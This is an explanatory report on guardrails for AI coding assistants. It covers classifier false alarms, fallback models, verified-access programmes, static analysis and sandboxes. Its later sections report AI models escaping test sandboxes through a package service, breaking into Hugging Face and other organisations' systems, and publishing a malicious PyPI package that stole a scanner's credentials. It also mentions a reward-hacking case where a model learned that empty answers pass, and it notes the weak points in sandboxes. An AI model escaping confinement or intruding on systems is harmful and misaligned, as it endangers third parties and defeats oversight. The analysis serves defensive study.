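Benchmarks give firmer numbers, because the tester knows every request and none comes from an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The tasks emphasise science and engineering, such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics processors run faster. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports on outside organisations' tests of Fable 5 in June.

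| Model | What the tester counted | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Calls to the model on FrontierBench | 42% |
| Fable 5 | Attempts on FrontierBench with at least one flag | 26% |
| Opus 5 | Calls to the model on FrontierBench | 5% |
| Opus 5 | Attempts on FrontierBench with at least one flag | 4% |
| Fable 5 | Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Fable 5 | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |

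OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers on FrontierBench, so a provider can let a strong model do this work without interruption. The benchmark doesn't measure whether OpenAI's guardrails caught as many attacks.

The first two rows also show that false alarms cluster. Flagged attempts were 26% of the total but contained at least 42% of the calls, so on average they were at least twice as long as the others. A classifier has more chances to err in a longer attempt. A flag may also repeat on every later call, because each call includes the earlier conversation. Loukides described losing a session this way.

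Some of the flags probably came from Fable 5's biology classifier, since FrontierBench includes computational biology. Most of the flags Artificial Analysis saw were also on science questions. The table therefore overstates how often guardrails block code, but it is still a fair measure of how often they interrupted harmless work on these tests.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported blocks in fewer than 5% of live sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by false alarms, not a false positive rate. The figure also counts a session with one block the same as a session with fifty, and it averages over all users, including people who never write code. A developer who works mostly on login systems could easily have a much higher rate.

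### Why fewer blocks need not mean fewer mistakes

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times. In July, it predicted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the new model's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's analysis of Fable 5.1's September release, paddo (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Most recently, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

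If the two reductions for Fable compound, a developer would now see roughly a sixth as many blocks as on Fable 5, though Anthropic didn't measure them in the same way. That is a large practical improvement. It doesn't reveal the false positive rate, because the number of blocks depends on correct decisions as well as mistakes:

blocks = harmless requests × false positive rate + harmful requests × recall

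Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 harmful. A 55% fall leaves 450 blocks. If these still include all 100 harmful requests, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 350 with no loss of protection. If they instead include 405 harmless requests and 45 harmful ones, the classifier has become less strict but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's statement about robustness suggests something closer to the first case, and a published recall figure alongside the fall in blocks would show which is right.

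Policy changes can also reduce blocks. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. Part of the drop in blocks therefore comes from allowing requests that the old policy correctly blocked. For Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that searching source code mostly helps the people who write it. Opus 5 still blocks searches of compiled programs, since attackers usually don't have the source code.

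The users may also change. In October 2026 Anthropic widened a programme that gives verified security professionals looser guardrails. If some of them then stopped using Fable for their security work, blocks on Fable would fall even if the classifier stayed the same. This matters only if Anthropic compared different periods or groups of users, and the reported figures don't include that detail.

For Opus 5, Anthropic came closer to measuring false alarms directly. It sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Because both systems were scored on the same sessions, a change in users can't explain the difference, but the result depends on which sessions the language model labelled as defensive. The sample may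 also leave out work that developers had stopped bringing to Claude because earlier guardrails blocked it.

Anthropic also tested for missed harmful requests, and found that Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful cybersecurity requests as Fable 5's. Together, the two results are much better evidence of a more accurate classifier than a fall in blocks alone would be. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, according to Anthropic, which gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its stronger cyber abilities.

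### Why defenders pay most

A web designer may never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, but someone who responds to break-ins works all day with malware samples, stolen passwords and descriptions of attacks. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8 during initial testing. Incident response is benign under Anthropic's policy, so blocks on it are likely false positives.

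Defenders also have less time to work around a block than attackers, who are free to choose an unguarded model from the start. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to deal with an attacker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), it turned to GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download, after a commercial model refused. A company that works with open models every day could switch quickly, but a hospital with a two-person IT department probably couldn't.

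Controlled tests are better suited than a single incident to showing how often this happens. In 2024 Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model declines harmless security requests that sound as though they might help an attacker. Like the student competition study by Campbell and colleagues, CyberSecEval 2 tested older models' own refusals, not the separate classifiers that cause many of today's blocks.

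The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms persists in more recent tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The Opus 5 results suggest that a better classifier can sometimes improve both rates.

False alarms can also leave software unrepaired. If a guardrail delays a fix by a day, the program stays vulnerable for that day, which puts its users at risk, though they may never have heard of the model. Nobody has published an estimate of this harm, and making one would be hard because the harm depends on whether an attacker finds the same flaw during the delay.

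### Sending the request to a weaker model

Anthropic still limits the effect of false alarms mainly by having another model answer. For Fable 5.2, that model is Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. This gives honest developers some help without giving attackers more than an older, widely available model would provide. On a simple debugging question, developers may not notice the difference between the models' answers.

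The difference is larger on difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The second group may have contained harder tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's September comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 avoids this problem because the two are the same model with different guardrails. According to paddo, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened.

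paddo concludes that the gap is real because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, though, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 falls just short of the usual test for ruling out chance. Anthropic's explanation makes a real cost likely, but its size is uncertain. paddo also says the benchmark contains no cybersecurity work, which goes a little further than a list of its main subjects can support.

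The benefit of a substitute model is clearest when the alternative is no answer. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Fable 5 got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but only 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's whole index by only 0.22 points, so the average barely shows a problem that would make the model useless to some scientists.

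Users also need to know which model answered. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find it. Programs that called Fable 5 directly received a refusal unless their developers had turned on the substitute model. Since July 2026, Anthropic has offered an automatic switch for such programs. This keeps them running, but a company that tested its software with one model may unknowingly depend on two.

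A weaker model can also be easier to attack. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1, 64% of requests went to a substitute model. Attacks succeeded only against the substitutes, never in the 2,826 responses that came directly from Fable 5.1. The comparison is skewed, though, because the classifiers had sent the substitutes the most suspicious requests. On another prompt injection benchmark, about half of the coding sessions switched to Opus 4.8 without any harm. Even so, a false alarm can leave an honest developer with a model that is less resistant to instructions planted in a repository.

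Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 with substitutes measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitutes answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A classifier can therefore make the final answer worse by passing a request to a more permissive model. Anthropic could reduce this problem by using newer substitutes, as it did when it moved biology requests to Opus 5, but a more capable substitute also gives more help to an attacker whom the classifier caught correctly.

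### Suspensions and appeals

Some guardrails act on an account instead of a single request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, says that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. OpenAI acknowledges that this may occasionally affect legitimate security research or defensive work, but expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic.

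If a company doesn't give each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may respond to a false alarm by suspending the whole organisation. For example, a company that runs a programming tutor for 10,000 students could lose the service for all of them because of one student's security homework. Identifiers let OpenAI suspend one person instead, after warnings and human review, but they also make it easier for OpenAI to follow each person's activity.

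A customer who thinks OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. That may be acceptable for a research project, but a company under attack needs an answer within minutes. Appeals are more useful for improving the classifier, because reviewing one produces a labelled example of a mistake. These examples will be unrepresentative, though, since people who can easily switch to another model have little reason to appeal.

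### What checking identity adds

Verified access deals with the problem before the false alarm occurs, by giving the guardrail evidence about the user that the text doesn't contain.

The table at the start of this section shows why that evidence is valuable. Suppose that only 10 in a million actions by verified users are harmful, instead of 100. With the same classifier, the share of correct alarms falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the guardrail blocks about 420 harmless actions for each attack it catches. A classifier that is worth using for the public may therefore not be worth using for this group. Verifying identity also lets the provider hold users responsible, which may deter people who would misuse an anonymous account.

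Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their security work, verify their identity and confirm that they meet the programme's security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Members get fewer blocks on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also invites organisations that do beneficial security work to apply for Mythos.

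OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, ties approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Users approved for a standard level, Daybreak Blue, need separate approval for the more specialised Daybreak Red. These narrow grants limit the damage if one account is misused, but a verified professional can still be blocked after switching to a different tool.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they are allowed to do, just as a licensed locksmith still needs the owner's permission to open a house. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each tool call with the approved scope of the work, and to stop if that review is unavailable. Anthropic normally limits members to their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. This makes permission easier to check, but doesn't prove that a given server belongs to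 the organisation.

Helton doubted how much Anthropic checked in the programme's early months, when approval took a few days and the process "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic's approval excluded ransomware, but Helton found that Opus 4.7 would still write it. This was one person's test of the April version, which predates the three levels and their security requirements, so it is weak evidence of how well the current programme works. It does show that verification needs limits that the system enforces.

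### Who verification leaves out

Independent researchers, often without an employer or a company address, find many of the flaws in public software. Anthropic accepts individuals who have a paid plan, but only at the Defense level, and reserves Red Team and Specialized access for organisations. A freelancer who tests clients' systems may therefore be unable to get the access a large competitor has, even with equal skill and the same permission from clients.

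Small security firms face a further hurdle because an approved member can't automatically use the programme to examine a customer's code. The firm has to submit a separate application for each service, and a named company officer must sign off on it. Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, such as a scanner built on the model. These rules keep members from passing powerful access to people Anthropic hasn't checked, but they favour companies with staff to handle the paperwork.

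Some groups may fail for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including whether someone could compel it to hand over access. A hospital in a country with a hostile government, for example, may have an excellent reason to want help and still be a risky customer. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized access.

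Verification also makes accounts more attractive to steal. A thief gets the looser guardrails and the owner's good reputation, so the provider may take longer to become suspicious. Anthropic is responding with stricter login rules. By December 15, 2026, members at the Defense level must use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and stop using API keys, the long passwords that let programs call a model. Until then, the keys expire every seven days. OpenAI requires developers who use GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models, to list the network addresses their requests may come from. These measures reduce the risk of theft by outsiders, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing their access.

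Privacy is a harder problem for security work than for most programming. A penetration tester's prompts may describe a client's unfixed security flaws, which would be useful to an attacker. Under its programme, Anthropic normally has to retain data, and people may review automated flags. Anthropic is preparing an option that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, organisations already exempt from retention on Fable or Mythos can join the programme without data retention.

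People sometimes choose not to use a model because of such rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. A security firm bound by a confidentiality agreement may also have to avoid the model. In that case, verification would remove the false alarms, but the firm still couldn't use the model on its client's code.

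## Analysing or isolating the program instead of reading it as text

A guardrail can analyse or isolate a program instead of judging it by its wording. Static analysis examines a program's structure without running it, and a sandbox limits what a program can do while it runs. Long before language models, programmers used static analysis mainly to catch their own mistakes and sandboxes mainly to contain software they didn't trust.

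### From source text to a warning

Suppose an online shop lets its staff look up orders by typing a customer's name into a web form. This Python code handles the request:

```python
name = request.form["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The first line reads what the person typed, the second joins it to fixed text to make a database command, and the third runs the command. The flaw is that the database receives a single piece of text, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote. Someone could type text that the database would treat as part of the command, and so read or change other customers' orders. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language of the command.

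A static analyser first splits the code into names, symbols and quoted strings, then arranges them in a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together. The third line becomes a call to `database.execute` with the variable `query` as its argument. The analyser discards comments and spacing at this stage, so a comment can't make the code look safer or more dangerous.

Some tools look for suspicious patterns at this level. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Bandit runs a set of security checks on a Python program's tree, and Semgrep applies rules that people write in a form resembling the code. A simple rule might flag every database command that a program builds by joining pieces of text. It would catch the shop's mistake but also flag a program that joins two fixed pieces, which is harmless.

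An analyser can distinguish these cases by tracking where data flows. It starts from a list of sources, the places where outside data enters a program, such as `request.form`. It marks `name` as tainted, meaning a stranger may control its value. Because the second line builds `query` from `name`, `query` becomes tainted too. The third line passes `query` to `database.execute`, which is on a list of sinks, the places where tainted data can do damage. The rule fires because tainted data has reached a sink without passing through any step that makes it safe.

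In a real program, the three lines might be in three different files. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can still connect them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains that CodeQL converts the source code into a database that includes the data flows, then runs its rules as queries on that database.

The repair is to send the command and the name separately:

```python
database.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
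```

The database now treats the name as data, so the rule no longer fires. The two versions contain almost the same words, so a text classifier could easily give them similar scores. An analyser also gives the same result every time. It covers paths through a program that no test exercises, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out.

Rice's theorem implies that no analyser can judge every program correctly, so developers have to choose between more false alarms and more missed flaws. Many choose more false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (2025) gives an example from OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security, in which the program's logic makes a query safe. The analyser reports the query anyway, because it detects only that a value from outside reaches it through another variable.

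### How much insecure code analysers find

Meta's CodeShield applies static analysis to code written by language models. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) used CodeShield, CodeQL and a third analyser to check model-written C and C++ programs. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) tested Meta's Insecure Code Detector, an analyser from the same Purple Llama project as CodeShield, on 50 hand-labelled answers per programming language and reported 96% precision and 79% recall. The precision would be lower where insecure code is rarer than in Meta's test.

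Those figures depend heavily on which flaws a test contains. Lunghi and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep on programs written for three collections of Python tasks, and counted only the programs that worked. The table shows the results for programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they tested.

| Collection | How the team judged security | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
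|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | Live attacks on the running program | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | A language model | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

The analysers did well only on RiskyPy, which includes only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a strong model's solution. Many of the flaws in SecEvalPlus have no pattern for a rule to match. For example, the shop program that shows an order to anyone who enters its number is missing a check but contains no suspicious code.

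A warning is useful only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general:

lift = precision / share of all programs that are insecure

On RiskyPy the lift was about 1.05, so a warning was barely better evidence than none. On BaxBench it was slightly below 1. It was higher on SecEvalPlus, about 1.2, but that figure is based on only about a dozen flagged programs. Semgrep's warning about servers that accept connections from any address, for example, is uninformative on BaxBench because the tasks require this so that the tests can reach the server.

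Given these results, a guardrail that blocks every program with a warning is hard to justify. On RiskyPy, such a guardrail would have blocked nearly 90% of the working programs, about half of them secure. Analysers can still be useful to a developer, who can read each warning and decide whether it matters.

### Using warnings to improve a model's code

An analyser's warnings can also help a model write safer code. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by rewarding it when CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser, found no problem of medium or higher severity in the programs it wrote. At first, the model learned that an answer with no code always passes. The team then gave the full reward only for answers that contained secure code, and 80% of it for refusing, since refusing is better than writing a vulnerable program.

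The analyser limits what a model can learn from such training. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, while MITRE's standard catalogue lists 943 types of weakness. Liu and colleagues collected vulnerable code covering 90 of those types, more than three times as many as the next best collection they compared. Their method was fast enough for training, though, because they checked programs in batches and could analyse thousands in under a minute.

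In one method that Lunghi and colleagues tested, Semgrep checks the program after each line the model completes. If it raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, using 1.7 times as many tokens. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work, without an analyser, reached 63.5% but used 18 times as many tokens, so the analyser's main contribution was to save tokens.

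On BaxBench, the same method reduced the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%. In 79 of 83 cases, models followed the warning about the server's address and removed the setting the task required, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. The two weaker models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly on any of the three collections, partly because they often broke a program when a repair required restructuring it.

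A fall in warnings is also weak evidence of better security. On RiskyPy, methods guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the improvement was significant under the separate security judge in only two. A model can rewrite a line so that it no longer matches the analyser's rule but still contains the flaw, which may then be harder for the next person to find.

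### Letting a language model sort the warnings

If an analyser raises too many false alarms, a language model can read each warning with the surrounding code and discard the mistaken ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes industrial systems that remove most false alarms this way while keeping high recall. It also warns that general-purpose coding agents can suppress real vulnerabilities along with the false alarms.

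Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested this on four sets of warnings they had labelled themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers from public data. They gave each of three models a coding standard to apply. The best model's F1 score for picking out false alarms ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Having models debate, or answer several times and take the most consistent result, usually didn't help. A company would therefore have to test a model on the company's own warnings before letting it discard any. Discarding a warning about a real flaw also does more harm than an ordinary false alarm, because the developer never sees the flaw.

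The two tools can also divide the work differently. *Trusting the Tool* describes a system called IRIS, in which the language model suggests which functions are sources and sinks, and the analyser tracks the data between them across a whole repository. The model supplies knowledge of unfamiliar libraries, and the analyser follows every step. But if the model leaves out a source, the analyser won't track any data that comes from it.

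### Malicious code may have no flaw

Ransomware can be well-written software. If it checks its inputs, handles errors properly and uses sound encryption, an analyser that looks for programming mistakes has nothing to report. The invoice backup is an even simpler case, because the line has no flaw whether the company or a thief runs it. Liu and colleagues therefore needed two separate checks. They used CodeGuru to detect insecure code and a language model with written guidelines to assess whether an answer would help an attacker.

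Analysts can write rules that detect malicious behaviour instead of flaws, and these work well in some settings. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. GuardDog, which tracks data flow, had an F1 score of 93.3%. The best tool, IntelGuard, reached 96.0% by giving a language model reports of known malware to compare with each package.

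Malicious packages are easier to recognise than malicious code in general because analysts know what a library should do. npm can run a package's scripts automatically during installation, but only 2.2% of packages have such scripts. An install script that collects passwords and sends them elsewhere has few innocent explanations. A guardrail that checks a chatbot's answer can't rely on similar expectations, because the user may have asked for a backup tool, a password manager or a lesson on either.

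Even on npm, the malicious and harmless packages called the same functions, and Guo and colleagues attribute most differences between the tools to how they handle this overlap. They rebuilt an earlier system, SocketAI, with the same language model as IntelGuard, and its recall was 49 points lower than IntelGuard's because it had only the code to judge. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) cites what appears to be SocketAI's original test, in which the system had 99% precision, an F1 score of 97% and a large lead over CodeQL. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, but such a wide gap between the results suggests that a score on one collection of malware does little to predict the score on another.

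GuardDog's score may be somewhat too high. The team used GuardDog and one other tool to find suspicious places in each package, and three experts judged the code at those places to decide which packages belonged in the malicious set. Packages in which both tools did poorly at finding suspicious code may have been less likely to be included.

Analysers also miss attacks outside the files they examine. Tools that analyse only code could not detect about 21% of the malicious packages, for example because the harmful instruction was in the package's settings file.

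### Fragments, other languages and unfinished programs

Much of the code that reaches a chatbot is incomplete. If someone pastes only the third line of the shop's program, it contains a value called `query` but not the code that shows where the value came from, so the analyser can't determine whether to mark it as tainted. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) measured this effect. On partial code, one analyser caught 6.3% of flaws that let outsiders run system commands, and 1.4% of cases where a program uses a value that may not exist. Its few warnings about missing values were all correct, so a developer could trust them but couldn't assume that code without a warning was free of the flaw.

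Each programming language also needs its own parser and mostly its own rules. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses it set out to study, and also used language models to look for them. A language model can read almost any language, including two mixed in one file, but its judgment may change with how the question is worded.

Some programs create part of their code while they run. A web framework may generate a page's script from a template, and malware may generate code as it runs to avoid detection. *CHASE* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation of static analysis, since the analyser reads the file without running it and the generated code doesn't exist until the program runs.

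### Running a program to see what it does

An observing sandbox runs a suspicious program in isolation and records its behaviour. HERCULE, one of the comparison tools in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), installs packages in isolated containers and monitors their system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. If a package that formats dates opens a folder of passwords during installation, the record will show it even if the package's code is unreadable.

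But each run follows only one path through the program, so it can miss behaviour that depends on the date, like the calendar program's birthday tune. Malware can also delay its harmful actions or check for a test environment before acting. In the npm study, detectors caught on average only 51.7% of packages that made this check.

Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion at all. They attribute this to npm not requiring a scan before publication. A sandbox that observes packages as they run would therefore probably catch many of today's malicious packages, but attackers would have more reason to use evasion once every package had to pass through one.

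Observing a program also requires running untrusted code, which can harm the observer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious package that a Claude model published on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, during a test that was supposed to be sealed off. A security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware, ran the package's hidden code, and the model obtained the company's credentials. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. A scanner that runs suspicious software needs strict limits on what the software can reach and should run where there are no useful credentials.

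Even a complete record of what a program does may not settle whether it is malicious. The record would show the invoice script sending a folder to files.example.com, but not whether the company had agreed to the transfer.

### Confining a program instead of judging it

A confining sandbox avoids some of these questions because it doesn't have to recognise harm. If a program can't reach the network, it can't send the invoices to anyone, whatever its author intended. The operating system enforces the limits on the running program and any programs it starts, including code that no classifier has read.

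When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, each agent worked in its own container on OpenAI's servers, with the user's code already inside, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). The container had internet access while it installed the software the project needed, but lost it before the agent took over. The agent therefore couldn't flood a website with traffic, damage a remote database by mistake or read a malicious web page. It might still follow instructions planted in a file in the repository, but it couldn't send the code elsewhere.

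Users wanted more flexibility, because an agent may discover halfway through a task that the project needs another library, which it can't install without an internet connection. By February 2026, OpenAI let users choose which websites the agent could reach for each project, though access remained off by default. OpenAI warned that turning access on brought back the risks of prompt injection and leaked credentials.

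Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run on a developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describe similar limits but quite different defaults.

| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and a temporary folder |
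| Network access | Off | No destinations until someone approves them |
| If a command needs more | Codex asks for approval | The user or auto mode's classifier decides, depending on the settings |

Both sandboxes also stop commands from changing certain files inside the project folder, such as the agent's settings, because a command could otherwise loosen the limits on later commands.

Credentials need separate protection. In the cloud version of Codex, passwords and keys are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials, so users must list the ones they want protected. Users can also set the sandbox to give a command a placeholder instead of a real password. Software outside the sandbox then swaps in the real password, but only on requests to approved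 destinations. A malicious command could copy the placeholder, but it wouldn't work anywhere else.

Anthropic's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. On Windows, commands run without the sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment. On any system, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands unconfined by default, though a company can change that setting so that Claude Code won't start. Anthropic says the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete boundary.

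### The cost of letting work through

The invoice backup would fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Its command, `rsync`, normally connects in a way that the sandbox doesn't support, even when the user has approved the destination. The backup fails whether a thief or an honest administrator runs it. The administrator can make it work by allowing the command to run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, but then the sandbox has protected the company only by requiring someone to make that decision.

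Such decisions may rarely be necessary, since most Codex actions in OpenAI's illustrative sample stayed within the sandbox. But the remaining actions reach other systems, so they include most of the opportunities for theft.

Approving a destination doesn't limit what a program sends there. Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the website but normally doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad destination such as github.com can allow data exfiltration, because the same site hosts a company's private code and strangers' public projects. A narrower list of approved sites is safer but interrupts work more often, and developers who tire of the interruptions may allow everything.

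Limits on files and on the network also depend on each other. A program that can read private keys and contact any server can steal the keys. Even without network access, a program that can change the user's startup files may arrange for another program, outside the sandbox, to make the connection later.

### When isolation fails

In July 2026, the attacker that Hugging Face was fighting turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test environments had no general internet access but could install software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet. The models exploited weaknesses in that service to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their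 test.

The escape used the sandbox's access to packages, the same exception that made the sandbox useful. Ordinary coding agents need packages too, so the problem isn't limited to hacking tests. OpenAI's monitoring was slow to catch the escape. One team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

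Anthropic's failures were simpler because its models didn't need to break out of anything to reach the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that its first search had missed. Meta has reported similar behaviour by its models.

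These tests show that a company can be wrong about whether its sandbox is closed. They don't show how often a coding agent would escape while repairing a website, because the models were told to attack computers, sometimes with no achievable solution. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a few harmless commands that users can ask the agent to run to check that the limits work, which is worth doing after any change to the settings.

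OpenAI has since added stronger sandboxes and rearranged its networks so that breaking into one workload isn't enough to reach the internet. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI also monitors its models' internal activity during training and testing. Staff must pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves, which is more practical for a laboratory testing its most dangerous systems than for a small company running a coding assistant.

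### Who controls the machine

The four methods need different information, and they also depend on who is in a position to use them.

| Method | What it sees | What it misses | Main cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The wording of prompts, answers and tool calls | Behaviour the wording doesn't show; facts outside the text | A check on every request; blocked legitimate work | The provider, or anyone who hosts a model |
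| Static analysis | Structure and data flow | Flaws without a rule; harmful purpose; code created at run time | Little computing; people's time to sort warnings | Anyone who has the code, ideally all of it |
| Observing sandbox | What the program does in one run | Other paths; actions the program holds back | Time and an isolated machine for each run | Anyone with a complete program that runs |
| Confining sandbox | Attempts to cross its limits | Harm within the limits; gaps in the isolation | Setup, approvals and work that fails | Whoever controls the machine where the program runs |

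Confinement offers limited protection against misuse, as the last cell of the table shows. While Codex works in OpenAI's cloud, OpenAI controls the machine and can cut off the network. But when the task ends, the user can copy the finished program to another computer, where OpenAI's sandbox has no effect, and a person who asked for ransomware would run it there.

An agent on the user's own computer is also outside the provider's control. The user can turn off Claude Code's sandbox or let particular commands bypass it, although an employer can lock many of these settings on its staff's machines. The sandbox is meant to protect honest users from an agent's mistakes and from planted instructions, and it does little to protect other people from a dishonest user.

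A provider could analyse or test a program on its own servers before handing it over. This might catch an insecure login page or obvious malware, but many answers are fragments that don't run, and testing the rest would make users wait. If a user splits a malicious program into ordinary parts, each part may pass both checks, and the full program may not exist until the user assembles it on a machine the provider can't see.
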